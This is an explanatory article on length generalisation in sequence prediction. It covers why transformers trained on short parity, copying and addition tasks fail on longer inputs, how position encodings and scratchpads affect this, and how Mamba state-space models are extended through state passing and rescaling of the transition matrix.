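# Length generalisation in sequence prediction

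## Sequence prediction and what counts as a longer sequence

Length generalisation is the ability of a sequence model to keep its accuracy on sequences longer than any in its training data. Machine learning researchers study it mostly in next-token predictors, which take the sequence so far and predict its next element, or token. A token may be a fragment of a word, a digit or a sensor reading. To generate text with a language model, software appends each predicted token to the sequence and runs the model again on the result.

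Training length and context length are easy to confuse. The training length is the length of the longest sequence the model was trained on. The context length is the number of past steps the model can use for one prediction. A weather model with a context length of seven days can process fifty years of records, using at most seven days of them for each prediction. If the software allows it, a language model with a training length of 8,000 tokens can receive a 100,000-token document and use all of it. Its context length is then much greater than its training length.

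### How models use the past

A transformer, the network design behind most large language models, stores information about every past token and goes through all of it at each step, in an operation called attention. From each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. At position t it multiplies the query with the key of each token up to that point, which gives one score per token. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (a step called softmax) and takes the weighted average of the values. This average doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so transformers usually need a position encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands in the sequence. Most language models use a rotary encoding. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this encoding rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends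 on their positions, so that position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. A model trained on 32,000-token sequences never computed a score across a distance of 50,000 tokens during training. Length also changes the weighted average. If one relevant token scores 8 and every other token scores 0, the relevant token gets about 75% of the weight among 1,000 others and about 3% among 100,000.

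A recurrent model instead carries a state, a fixed-size summary of the past, and updates it at each step by h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the new token and f is the same function throughout. The prediction depends on h_t alone. (Linear dynamical systems, the setting of the provable results on short contexts, also carry a state.) In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) argue that this difference affects what the models learn. A transformer can work out a token's effect later, from the full past. A recurrent network has to fold each token into the state when it arrives or lose it, which pushes training towards one small update that works at every step. Such an update can run for any number of steps with constant computation per step, but the states it reaches after 100,000 steps may not resemble those from training.

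### Why training sequences are short

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence of 512,000 tokens is 64 times as long as one of 8,000 and needs about 4,000 times as many comparisons. Developers therefore do most of the training on short sequences and move to longer ones afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and increased the length to 16,000, then 64,000, then a million. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in sequences of about 8,000, then on 1.09 trillion at 32,000, half a trillion at 128,000, and 0.32 trillion at 512,000. By the definition above, that model's training length is 512,000, but fewer than 2% of its training tokens came in sequences that long.

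More money would not entirely fix this, because long documents are rare. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes the documents in its corpus as longer than most text from the internet, but their median length is 1,855 tokens and only about 1 in 40 reaches 32,000. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) splits 1,000 validation documents by length, and the median is 304 tokens in the shorter half and 1,230 in the longer. Scarcity also varies by subject. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports gathering about 21 million documents to extend a model to a million tokens. The mathematics sources supplied only two documents in the 128,000-token group and none longer, so the model can have a training length of a million tokens with almost no training on long mathematics documents.

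### Three questions under one name

Researchers use "length generalisation" for at least three different things.

The term most often refers to whether a model trained on inputs up to length n works on longer ones. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) gives a strict version, in which a model trained up to length T must make zero errors at every length. This standard suits arithmetic but not ordinary text, where no predictor reaches zero error at any length. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) uses a looser test based on perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model passes if its perplexity, measured separately at each position, stays at or below a reference level out to some chosen length beyond the training context. Passing does not guarantee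 anything about performance beyond that chosen length.

Length generalisation can also mean learning to predict well from a short context. Marsden, Dogariu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Length Generalization in Sequence Prediction via Spectral Filtering*, ask whether a predictor that learns with only the last L steps can do about as well as the best predictor with a much longer context. They compare the two by total loss over the whole sequence. The short-context predictor never meets an input of unfamiliar size, because its window always holds L steps, but it may lack information it needs. For example, the task might be to report, after each random bit in a stream, whether the number of ones so far is odd. A predictor that sees only the last ten bits does no better than chance once the stream is longer than that, since the bits outside the window contain an odd number of ones half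 the time. If it can also use the previous correct answer, it needs only one step of context, because it can keep that answer when the new bit is 0 and flip it when the new bit is 1. The same task can therefore need unlimited context or almost none, depending on what the recent past contains. Marsden and colleagues also warn that a predictor that does badly on long-memory problems whatever its context will do no worse when the context shrinks, so the comparison is informative only against a benchmark that predicts well.

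A longer sequence can also mean a longer output, where the test is whether a model stays correct when it writes more than it did in training. This matters most for scratchpads, also called chains of thought, which are the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a scratchpad might hold the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, the last of which is the answer. A thousand bits need a thousand such steps, so a longer input forces a longer output. In the setting of Marsden and colleagues, the true answer arrives after every prediction, so a mistake at one step need not spoil the next. A model that continues from its own scratchpad gets no such correction. If it makes each parity update wrongly with probability 1 in 1,000, independently, its final answer is right about 98% of the time after 20 steps and about 57% after 1,000, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy would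 fall further if a second mistake didn't cancel the first. An error in parity persists without growing, but other procedures can magnify it. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, separate error accumulation from error amplification in a simplified model that learns from finite runs of a step-by-step fitting procedure. They find that when the training contexts are short, a larger supply of worked steps can make long runs worse before it makes them stable.

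A model can also fail on long outputs by stopping too early. *LongWriter* (2024) reports that eight language models of its time all had a maximum output of around 2,000 words, and that for one of them this limit changed with the length of the longest outputs in its fine-tuning data. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), small transformers that had learned to copy strings stopped too early on longer strings, though the part they had copied was correct. If the whole answer is marked right or wrong, a correct but incomplete copy scores zero, the same as nonsense.

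### A rule that agrees with parity up to 20 bits

Short training examples alone cannot determine the correct rule for longer inputs, however many there are. Consider parity, where the task is to output 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. Suppose the training data contain all 2,097,150 strings of 1 to 20 bits, each with its correct answer. Parity fits all of them, but so does the rule "take the parity of the first 20 bits and ignore the rest". At 21 bits the two rules disagree whenever the last bit is 1, and at every greater length they also disagree on exactly half of all strings, so the second rule's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% once strings exceed 20 bits.

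Many other rules also fit the training data, because it is compatible with any assignment of answers to the 2,097,152 strings of 21 bits. Adding more examples of the same lengths cannot help, because the training data already includes all of them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) therefore distinguishes a task's sample complexity, the number of examples needed to learn it, from its length complexity, how long those examples must be.

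If a model trained on this data still gets 100-bit strings right, the explanation has to lie in the learner. Its architecture and training procedure led to one of the rules that fit the data and also work past 20 bits. The usual term for this is inductive bias, which *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines as the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns for a given dataset. Inductive bias can also be called a "preference", as long as the word means only a regularity in what training produces.

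A learner's preference among rules can be absolute or a ranking. It is absolute if the learner cannot represent most of the rivals at all, and agreement on short strings may then force agreement everywhere. Henry and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a restricted class of transformers, given examples past a certain length, though parity itself falls outside that class. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) considers a ranking, in which the learner returns the least complex rule that fits. Whether this learner chooses parity depends on how it measures complexity. Measuring by program length favours parity, because a program for the rival has to mention the number 20 and a program for parity does not. For a network with separate weights for each position, however, "twenty positions in use, the rest at zero" may well be the simpler description. The paper also cautions that even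 a learner of this sort might need impractically long training inputs before it extends correctly.

Networks differ in which rule they learn when several fit the training data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained each network on one example, with l copies of *a* as the input and l copies of *b* as the output, then tested it on inputs up to ten letters shorter or longer. Two natural rules fit the example: write as many *b*s as there are *a*s, or always write l *b*s. They trained each design 100 times with different random seeds. With l = 40, a recurrent design called the LSTM (long short-term memory) learned to count in at least 99% of runs, but with l = 10 it never fully learned to. Transformers wrote the fixed string in over 97% of runs at every l tested. At each l, both designs saw the same data and both rules fitted it perfectly, so the difference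 came from the designs. These were one-layer networks trained on a single example, very different from modern language models, so the result does not settle which design extends better in general.

### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot tell the rules apart

Researchers usually set aside a random part of the data, train the model on the rest, and test it on the part set aside, so both parts have the same range of lengths. Parity and its 20-bit rival both score 100% on such a test set, however large it is. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as a general weakness of machine-learning practice: when several predictors do equally well on data like the training data, this procedure cannot identify which will also do well on different data. Trained models can learn such rivals too. Ebrahimi and colleagues found signs that transformers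 trained on several lengths at once tend to learn a separate solution for each length, and such a model would get a perfect score on a test at those lengths.

An average score can hide failures on long examples if the test set contains only a few of them. On a test set with KL3M's mix of lengths, a model that fails on every document of 32,000 tokens or more but handles the rest perfectly still scores about 97.5% when each document counts equally. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy separately at each length they test beyond the training data. Even then, the results rule out only some of the incorrect rules that fit the training data. A test on 40-bit strings can rule out a rule that stops working beyond 20 bits, but not one that stops working beyond 40.

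## Transformers trained on short algorithmic tasks

Many experiments on length generalisation in transformers use tasks such as parity, addition and copying, because a short program can generate examples of any length and check the answers exactly. The transformers usually reach perfect or nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but their accuracy falls rapidly at longer lengths.

### Accuracy beyond the training length

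Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks of several designs on 15 tasks. Their transformers were small, with five layers and a width of 64. They trained each one for a million steps on sequences of 1 to 40 symbols and tested it on lengths from 41 to 500. They tried five ways of handling position and repeated every setting with ten different sets of random starting weights. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that the transformers predicted correctly on the longer sequences.

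| Task | Chance | Best run | Mean over seeds, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 52.0 | 50.4 ± 0.7 |
| Writing a string twice | 50 | 52.8 | 52.8 ± 0.0 |
| Binary addition | 50 | 54.3 | 51.7 ± 1.3 |
| Reversing a string | 50 | 62.3 | 56.1 ± 2.7 |
| Checking whether the first and last symbols match | 50 | 96.4 | 67.7 ± 15.2 |
| Sorting symbols of five kinds | 20 | 91.9 | 35.7 ± 23.1 |

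These scores measure accuracy per symbol, so a transformer that gets 52.8% on the copying task almost never produces a whole correct copy. They are also averages over 460 test lengths, only 40 of which are within twice the training length. A model that added perfectly up to length 80 and performed at chance on longer inputs would score 54.3%, the same as the best transformer on binary addition. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a model that generalises slightly beyond the training length from one that doesn't generalise at all.

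Making the model larger did not help with parity. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) took four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model already trained on ordinary text, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. All four failed on the longer strings in much the same way. The models also learned to find the final value of a variable in short Python programs made of true-or-false assignments. After training on programs of 3 to 8 lines, they were nearly perfect at those lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer programs, up to 19 lines.

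The length of the training examples can matter more than model size. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of addition by Nogueira and others (2021), in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Some models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain amount of data, more examples made little difference.

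Henry and colleagues measured the trade-off between the number of examples and their length. They trained small transformers without position encodings and tested them on strings five times the training length. Longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In one task, for example, the network has to detect whether a string of *a*s and *b*s contains at least six blocks, where a block is a run of the same letter. Each letter has a 5% chance of differing from the one before it, so a string of 40 letters reaches six blocks only about 4% of the time, while a string of 100 letters does so about 55% of the time. Most short strings therefore have too few blocks to show the network what it has to detect. Training on longer strings requires no assumptions about how to solve the task, but it does require correct answers for those strings.

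### Variation between runs

The table also shows that scores depend heavily on the random seed. On the sorting task, the best run scored 91.9% and the mean was 35.7%. Delétang and colleagues report the best run as their main result because they want to know whether a design can learn the right procedure at all. Someone who trains a single model should expect a score closer to the mean.

Validation on the training lengths doesn't show which runs will generalise to longer inputs. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same parity data with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). The models had about the same loss on strings of the training lengths but very different accuracy on longer ones. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), a study of addition, states a similar conclusion in its title. Developers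 therefore have to test on longer examples to find the model that generalises best, though they could have used those examples for training.

This variation also makes comparisons based on only a few runs less reliable. On the task of matching first and last symbols, scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average of three runs has a standard error of about 9 points.

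### Positions that never occurred in training

Transformers fail on longer sequences partly because those sequences contain positions the network has never processed. Suppose a transformer trains on sequences of up to 40 tokens, with an absolute position encoding that adds a vector for each position to the representation of the token there. Training fits the network's weights using only the vectors for positions 1 to 40. If the vectors are stored in a learned table, it has no entry for position 41, so the model cannot run on a longer input. If a formula of sines and cosines generates the vectors, position 41 has one, but the weights were never fitted to it. The queries and keys computed from that vector may give scores unlike those in training. If so, the softmax puts weight on the wrong tokens, and the later layers receive averages unlike those they learned to process.

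Delétang and colleagues looked for this effect in a transformer trained to reverse strings. They projected the outputs of its first layer onto two dimensions. Strings of length 40 and 50 gave similar patterns, but strings of length 150 gave a completely different one.

Relative encodings use the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. Several of them add a bias to the attention score:

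score(i, j) = q_i · k_j + b(i, j)

Here q_i is the query at position i, k_j is the key at position j, and b depends only on the distance between them. In T5, another Google language model, the network learns one value of b for each range of distances. All distances beyond a threshold share a value, so a distance of 5,000 gets a value already fitted in training. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) sets b = −r|i − j| for a constant r, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. With the rotary encoding, a new distance can still give a score unlike any in training.

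A transformer that reads from left to right can work without position encoding, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. If an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) spreads its weight evenly at position t, a marker at the start of the sequence gets weight 1/t, and the network can compute t from that. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the first layer of such a network can recover absolute positions and that later layers can turn them into relative ones.

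Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five options for encoding position: no encoding, T5's bias, ALiBi, rotary, and sine-and-cosine vectors. They trained transformers of about 107 million parameters from scratch with each option on ten tasks, including parity, addition and copying. On most tasks the training length was 20 and the tests went up to 40, with three random seeds per setting. All five options did almost perfectly at the training lengths on most tasks. On longer inputs, the models without an encoding ranked highest on average, with T5's bias close behind, ALiBi in the middle, and the rotary and sine-and-cosine encodings doing poorly. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) also cites earlier work in which absolute and rotary encodings generalised poorly to longer inputs. The rankings from Kazemnejad and colleagues are relative, so the top method on a task may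 still fail at it. With three seeds, small differences in rank may also be noise.

Delétang and colleagues also tried leaving out the positional encoding, but their transformers still failed to generalise, partly because the tests went to 12.5 times the training length instead of twice. Their transformers also read the whole input at once instead of from left to right, so without an encoding they had no information about order and could not reverse a string. But parity doesn't depend on order, and even with no unfamiliar position vectors to deal with, none of the runs without an encoding got above 52% on it. Unseen positions therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the failure on parity.

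### Position encodings that depend on the task

ALiBi works best when the relevant tokens are recent. In copying, the token to write next is always about one full string back, so ALiBi's penalty on attending to it grows with the length of the string. Models with no positional encoding or with T5's bias have fewer built-in assumptions about where the relevant information is. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, when trained on addition with a scratchpad, both of these kinds of model attended to a mixture of nearby and distant tokens, while models with ALiBi strongly favoured nearby ones.

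Position coupling builds in much more knowledge of the task by giving the same position number to tokens that belong together, such as the units digits of two numbers and of their sum. The person preparing the data marks which digits to combine, so the network doesn't have to discover this. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) applies the method to parity with a scratchpad that lists the parity after each bit. For this task, the position numbers depend only on the length of the sequence, so a program can assign them without looking at the bits. But whoever writes the program still has to know that each line of the scratchpad corresponds to one input bit, and not every task has such a simple correspondence.

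A transformer can copy a string without using positions if every token is different. It looks up the token it has just written in the original string, then writes the one that follows. This works at any length because each lookup has only one match. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) cites work by Jelassi and others (2024) in which transformers copied strings longer than those in training when no token repeated, but failed when tokens did repeat. Delétang and colleagues used strings with only two symbols, so looking up a single symbol would nearly always find many matches. Two copying experiments can therefore give opposite results solely because their vocabularies differ.

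### Attention spread over more tokens

Longer inputs also weaken attention to the right token, as in the earlier example of a token that scores 8 while the rest score 0. The size of the effect follows from the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the relevant token scores a points more than each of the others, its weight among n tokens is

e^a / (e^a + n − 1).

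If the right token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, its weight among 50 tokens is e^5/(e^5 + 49), or about 0.75. Among 5,000 tokens, the weight falls to e^5/(e^5 + 4,999), or about 0.03. The right token still has the largest weight, but the wrong ones now contribute 97% of the average. Keeping the weight at 0.75 would require a score advantage of about 9.6, and training on 50-token examples does little to push the advantage that high.

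Izzo and colleagues describe a theoretical version of this problem. If a transformer's weights are bounded, the influence of any fixed number of recent tokens shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. That would rule out operations that trained transformers do perform, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. In their model, they therefore multiply the part of the score that depends on nearby positions by the logarithm of the sequence length. If the same scaling applied to the whole score in the example above, an advantage of 5 at 50 tokens would become 10.9 at 5,000, and the relevant token would get a weight of about 0.91.

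This remedy assumes that attention should pick out a few tokens. If a head needs to average over the whole sequence, the scaling magnifies differences between its scores. A score difference of 0.5 at 50 tokens gives one token about 1.6 times the weight of another. At 5,000 tokens, the scaling raises that ratio to about 3.

Counting has a related difficulty even when every token should get equal weight. A head that averages evenly over n bits, k of them ones, outputs the proportion k/n rather than the count k. Changing a zero to a one flips the parity but changes the proportion by only 1/n, which is 0.025 at 40 bits and 0.002 at 500. On longer inputs, the later layers therefore have to give opposite answers for values much closer together than any they had to separate in training.

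Delétang and colleagues found this kind of averaging in a transformer trained on a navigation task. The input is a list of moves around a circle of five places (stay, forward or back), and the output is the final place. The best transformer scored 61.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. Its first layer computed how often each move occurred, which is enough to work out the final place on short sequences. At length 20, the activations in its last layer formed five clear clusters, one for each answer. On longer sequences the clusters drifted towards the centre and overlapped, so accuracy declined gradually.

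The shrinkage comes from averaging. If n independent values each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.14 for 50 tokens and 0.014 for 5,000. The variance of the attention output therefore approaches zero as the sequence grows. A normalisation step after attention can scale the output back up, which should help if the later layers fail only because their inputs are too small. But it can't restore the balance between relevant and irrelevant tokens, because a token that supplies 3% of the average before rescaling still supplies 3% afterwards.

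### Failure without any extra tokens

Anil and colleagues also ran a parity experiment whose result neither of these mechanisms can explain. Every string had 30 bits, in both training and testing, so there were no new positions and no extra tokens to attend to. The training strings had between 10 and 20 ones, and the test strings had between 1 and 30.

The model got 100% accuracy within the training range. Outside it, accuracy was no better than guessing on average, but it alternated between 0% and nearly 100% each time the number of ones increased by one. The model tended to give one fixed answer whenever ones heavily outnumbered zeros and another whenever zeros heavily outnumbered ones, so it was right at every other count.

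This is what one would expect from a network that estimates the number of ones and then outputs the answer it learned for that number, since it learned no answer for 25 ones. A network that kept a running parity would work for any number of ones. Better position encodings or sharper attention would not make a network that estimates the count keep a running parity instead.

The experiments with Python programs support the same conclusion. The models performed well on programs with more lines than any in training, provided the longest chain of dependent assignments was no longer than in training. The number of dependent steps caused more difficulty than the number of tokens.

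### Scratchpads

A scratchpad of running parities seems like the natural remedy, because each line depends only on the previous line and one new bit. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites several papers to support the view that transformers need a scratchpad to solve parity efficiently. The scratchpad also builds in a lot of knowledge about the task, since whoever writes the training examples has already chosen the procedure and worked through the steps, which the model only has to learn to imitate.

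Anil and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on scratchpads still didn't do well on longer strings. When the input was longer than in training, the model made mistakes even in the first few lines of the scratchpad, which it would have got right on a short input, so the build-up of small errors over more steps doesn't fully explain the failure. The model apparently failed to find the correct input bit when there were more bits to choose from.

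To test whether unfamiliar positions caused the errors, the researchers added dummy tokens to the inputs and scratchpads. The padding kept the total number of tokens constant and put each input bit at a fixed distance from the scratchpad line that used it. This helped, but substantial errors remained, so they concluded that the main problem was distraction by the other bits, not unfamiliar positions.

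Kazemnejad and colleagues tested scratchpads with all five of their position options on addition, parity and four other mathematical and reasoning tasks, cutting the training length to 8 to save memory. They also varied the scratchpad format, for example by including or leaving out a copy of the remaining input at every step. Scratchpads helped only with addition, whatever the format. The position encoding still mattered for addition, and no encoding and T5's bias again did best.

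*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* names its method after the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time according to a fixed list of rules. Such a list exists for every computable task, but someone still has to find it and turn it into training examples, so the method still requires knowing how to solve the task.

Anil and colleagues had more success when they put the worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They used a 128-billion-parameter version of LaMDA and rewrote parity as a story in which a series of named people each flip a coin or leave it. The model writes down which side is up after each person. Given examples with only three or four people, it could write correct scratchpads for 20, though not always. The format helped here too. Each person in the question had a number that counted down to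 one, and the model repeated these numbers in its answer, which helped it find the next person and stop after the last one.

Fine-tuning the model with worked examples in its prompts further improved its accuracy on coin flips, including on longer problems. On Python programs, which the model did not handle well to begin with, this worked about as well as fine-tuning without the examples. Anil and colleagues suggest that the gain depends on a skill the model already has from pretraining, but they leave a proper test of this to later work.

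Another approach has the network repeat the same layers several times. Izzo and colleagues mention that looped and recurrent transformers, which work this way, have improved length generalisation. These designs assume that a longer problem needs more repetitions of the same operation, which is true of parity and addition but not of every task. A person or a learned rule must also set the number of repetitions for each input.

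### From small models to large ones

Researchers who train small models from scratch have control that they don't have with commercial language models. They know exactly how long the training examples were, and they can repeat a run with ten seeds or change the number of ones in the input while keeping the number of tokens fixed. These experiments could therefore separate causes that normally occur together.

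A failure in such an experiment does not prove that a design cannot solve the task. Delétang and colleagues point out that some setting of its weights might solve it, but that their training procedure did not find that setting.

Comparisons between small models may also not hold for larger ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models of about a billion parameters on computer code, using sequences of 1,024 tokens: one with rotary encoding, one with ALiBi and one with no positional encoding. All three predicted code about equally well at the training length, but the rotary model's perplexity rose sharply on longer sequences. The other two models' perplexity stayed steady up to almost twice the training length, and beyond that ALiBi was more stable.

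In preliminary experiments, the researchers then fine-tuned these larger models on the small tasks, and the differences between encodings disappeared. The test problems were much shorter than 1,024 tokens, so even the "long" ones used positions that the models had seen in pretraining. A ranking of encodings based on models that had never seen position 21 is therefore little help in predicting how a large model will handle a 40-digit sum. It may be more relevant to inputs longer than any in the large model's training data.

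Predicting long text well also doesn't show that a model can solve long algorithmic tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite Chi and others (2023), who found that a fixed window, which blocks attention to anything further back, can reproduce ALiBi's stable perplexity on long text. Much of ordinary text is predictable from the last few sentences, so a model can score well on a long document while ignoring most of it. A model can't solve parity this way, because changing any single bit changes the answer.

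The fine-tuned LaMDA models are the best evidence here that the failure on parity isn't confined to small networks. But they date from 2022, and results in the same study depended heavily on how the task was presented.

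## Recurrent and state-space models run past their training length

Although a recurrent model can run for any number of steps, its accuracy can collapse on long inputs. In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Mamba-2, a recurrent language model, on long texts from the PG19 dataset. Its perplexity rose from 9.5 at 2,000 tokens, about its training length, to 25 at 8,000 tokens and 1,479 at 64,000. Two of the explanations for transformers' failures on long inputs don't apply to Mamba-2, because it has no position vectors to run out of and no softmax to spread its attention too thinly.

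### States that training never reached

Mamba is a state-space model, which is a recurrent model with a linear state update:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t
y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t determines how much of the old state remains, B_t how the new input enters the state, and C_t how the output depends on the state. Training normally starts every sequence from a state of zeros.

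Tokens at position 50,000 of a text are much like tokens at position 500, so if a model fails only at the later position, its state is the likely reason. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) calls this the unexplored states hypothesis. A model trained on 2,048-token sequences only encounters states that arise within 2,048 steps of the zero state. If longer sequences produce different states, the model has not learned to handle them, and a long training run makes this worse because the model overfits to the early states.

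Several of their measurements fit this hypothesis. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the standard deviation of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at 2,048. A few parts of the state caused this growth, while most stayed stable. Models trained on longer sequences also did better on inputs beyond their training length. An 85-million-parameter model with a training length of 1,024 handled longer text well at first. It began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a common rule for matching data to model size. But raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training also made a model worse on long inputs, which the hypothesis doesn't obviously predict.

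Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how strongly the beginning of a sequence affects a much later prediction. They compared the model's next-token probabilities q given the whole sequence with its probabilities when the first t tokens are missing:

EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σ_v |q(v | x_{0:T}) − q(v | x_{t:T})|

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The result, called effective remembrance, is 0 if the missing tokens make no difference and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common. At 8,192 tokens, the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 depended heavily on the very first tokens, although in ordinary text, tokens from thousands of steps back should rarely matter much.

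### Changing the initial state

To test the hypothesis directly, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu changed the state from which each training sequence starts. Applying the update repeatedly gives

h_t = (terms from x_0, …, x_t) + A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_0 h_{−1},

so a different initial state h_{−1} adds one term and leaves the others as they were. They took three trained Mamba-2 models and gave each 100 more training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of initial state.

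| Initial state in the extra training | 370M parameters | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise with one fixed variance | Slightly better | No improvement | No improvement |
| Noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence ("state passing") | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |
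| Final state of the previous chunk of the same long sequence | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |

With 500 steps, about 0.1% of the pre-training budget, they extended models from training sequences of 2,000 tokens to inputs of 128,000.

These experiments give better evidence about cause than the measurements do. All four methods used the same number of extra steps, so extra training alone can't explain why only some worked. The results improved as the initial states became more like the ones that long sequences produce. State passing worked about as well as continuing the same text, even though its initial state came from an unrelated sequence. The model therefore needed to train on states with a long history, but those states didn't have to come from long documents. State passing supplies them by using the final state of one sequence as the initial state of another.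 It resets the state to zero only one time in ten, so a state can build up over many sequences.

Training on realistic states is therefore enough to fix these models, but the experiments don't show how it does so. After state passing, the state's distribution no longer changed much beyond 2,048 tokens. The model may have learned to use the unfamiliar states, or it may have stopped producing them. The states' norm (overall size) was larger than before at almost every position, so the model didn't simply learn to keep its states small.

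As with ALiBi, steady perplexity may only mean that the model ignores distant text, and effective remembrance of distant tokens fell after state passing. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore tried tasks that require distant information. After they fine-tuned the 780-million-parameter model on 2,048-token examples, starting from the matched noise, it found a five-digit passkey in texts of 256,000 tokens with perfect accuracy. This shows that the state can carry information well past the training length, but the passkey text mostly repeats the same few sentences, so the state has little else to store. State passing also improved results on BABILong, a harder test of reasoning over long texts, with reasonable scores up to 256,000 tokens.

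### Rescaling the transition matrix

Lu and colleagues trace the failure to the matrix A_t. In Mamba this is exp(−Δ_t A), where A holds fixed positive numbers and Δ_t is a step size that the model computes from the current token. Each step therefore multiplies each component of the state by a factor between 0 and 1. These factors are the eigenvalues of A_t, and a component with an eigenvalue near 1 retains information for many steps. The 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has eigenvalues near 0 and near 1 throughout its layers.

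A simple case shows how eigenvalues near 1 can lead to unfamiliar states. Suppose one component has a constant eigenvalue λ and receives independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. After t steps its variance is

(1 − λ^{2t}) / (1 − λ²).

If λ = 0.99, the variance settles within a few hundred steps, so training on 2,048 tokens covers its full range. If λ = 0.9999, the variance is still growing at 2,048 steps, and by 8,192 steps the standard deviation is about 1.5 times what it was at 2,048.

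Lu and colleagues derive a formula for the eventual size of the state under similar simplifications. They conclude that the state explodes when eigenvalues approach 1 and vanishes when they approach 0. The claim about vanishing is doubtful, because with an eigenvalue of 0 the state is just the latest input term, which doesn't shrink as the sequence grows. Their measurements support the claim about explosion. On PG19, the largest state norm in any layer was 161 at 2,000 tokens, 876 at 8,000 and 1,241 at 16,000, and it stayed near that level up to 64,000.

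Their remedy is to multiply A by a scaling factor. Doubling A squares every eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue of 0.9999 becomes 0.9998 and that component's memory halves. They choose one factor per layer using 20 text samples of the target length and leave the other weights unchanged. The table gives perplexity on PG19 at 64,000 tokens for this method and for MambaExtend, an earlier method that scales Δ_t instead.

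| Model | Unmodified | Scaling Δ_t | Scaling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4B | 444 | 1,648 | 19 |
| Mamba, 2.8B | 509 | 60 | 40 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 1,479 | 27.5 | 4.7 |

Scaling A did not always work better than scaling Δ_t. For the smaller Mamba at 32,000 tokens, scaling A gave a perplexity of 14.9, compared with 5.3 for scaling Δ_t. Scaling A also cut Mamba-2's perplexity from 9.5 to 4.4 at 2,000 tokens, where the unmodified model had no length problem to fix. One number per layer seems unlikely to produce such a large drop, so the scaled and unmodified figures may not be comparable.

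Doubling A and doubling Δ_t have the same effect on the eigenvalues, because only their product appears in the exponent. But Δ_t also controls how strongly each new token enters the state. So the advantage over MambaExtend doesn't show that A is the problem either. A simpler reading of the table is that it usually helps to change how fast the state fades without changing what goes into it.

The two accounts agree that the state drifts away from its training range on long inputs, but disagree about what has to change. According to Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, the model needs training on the states it will reach. Lu and colleagues change only how fast the state fades. Their success shows that retraining isn't always necessary, though they used long samples to choose the scaling factors. The larger states after state passing show that a large norm isn't harmful in itself, but eigenvalues near 1 could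 still be the source of the drift.

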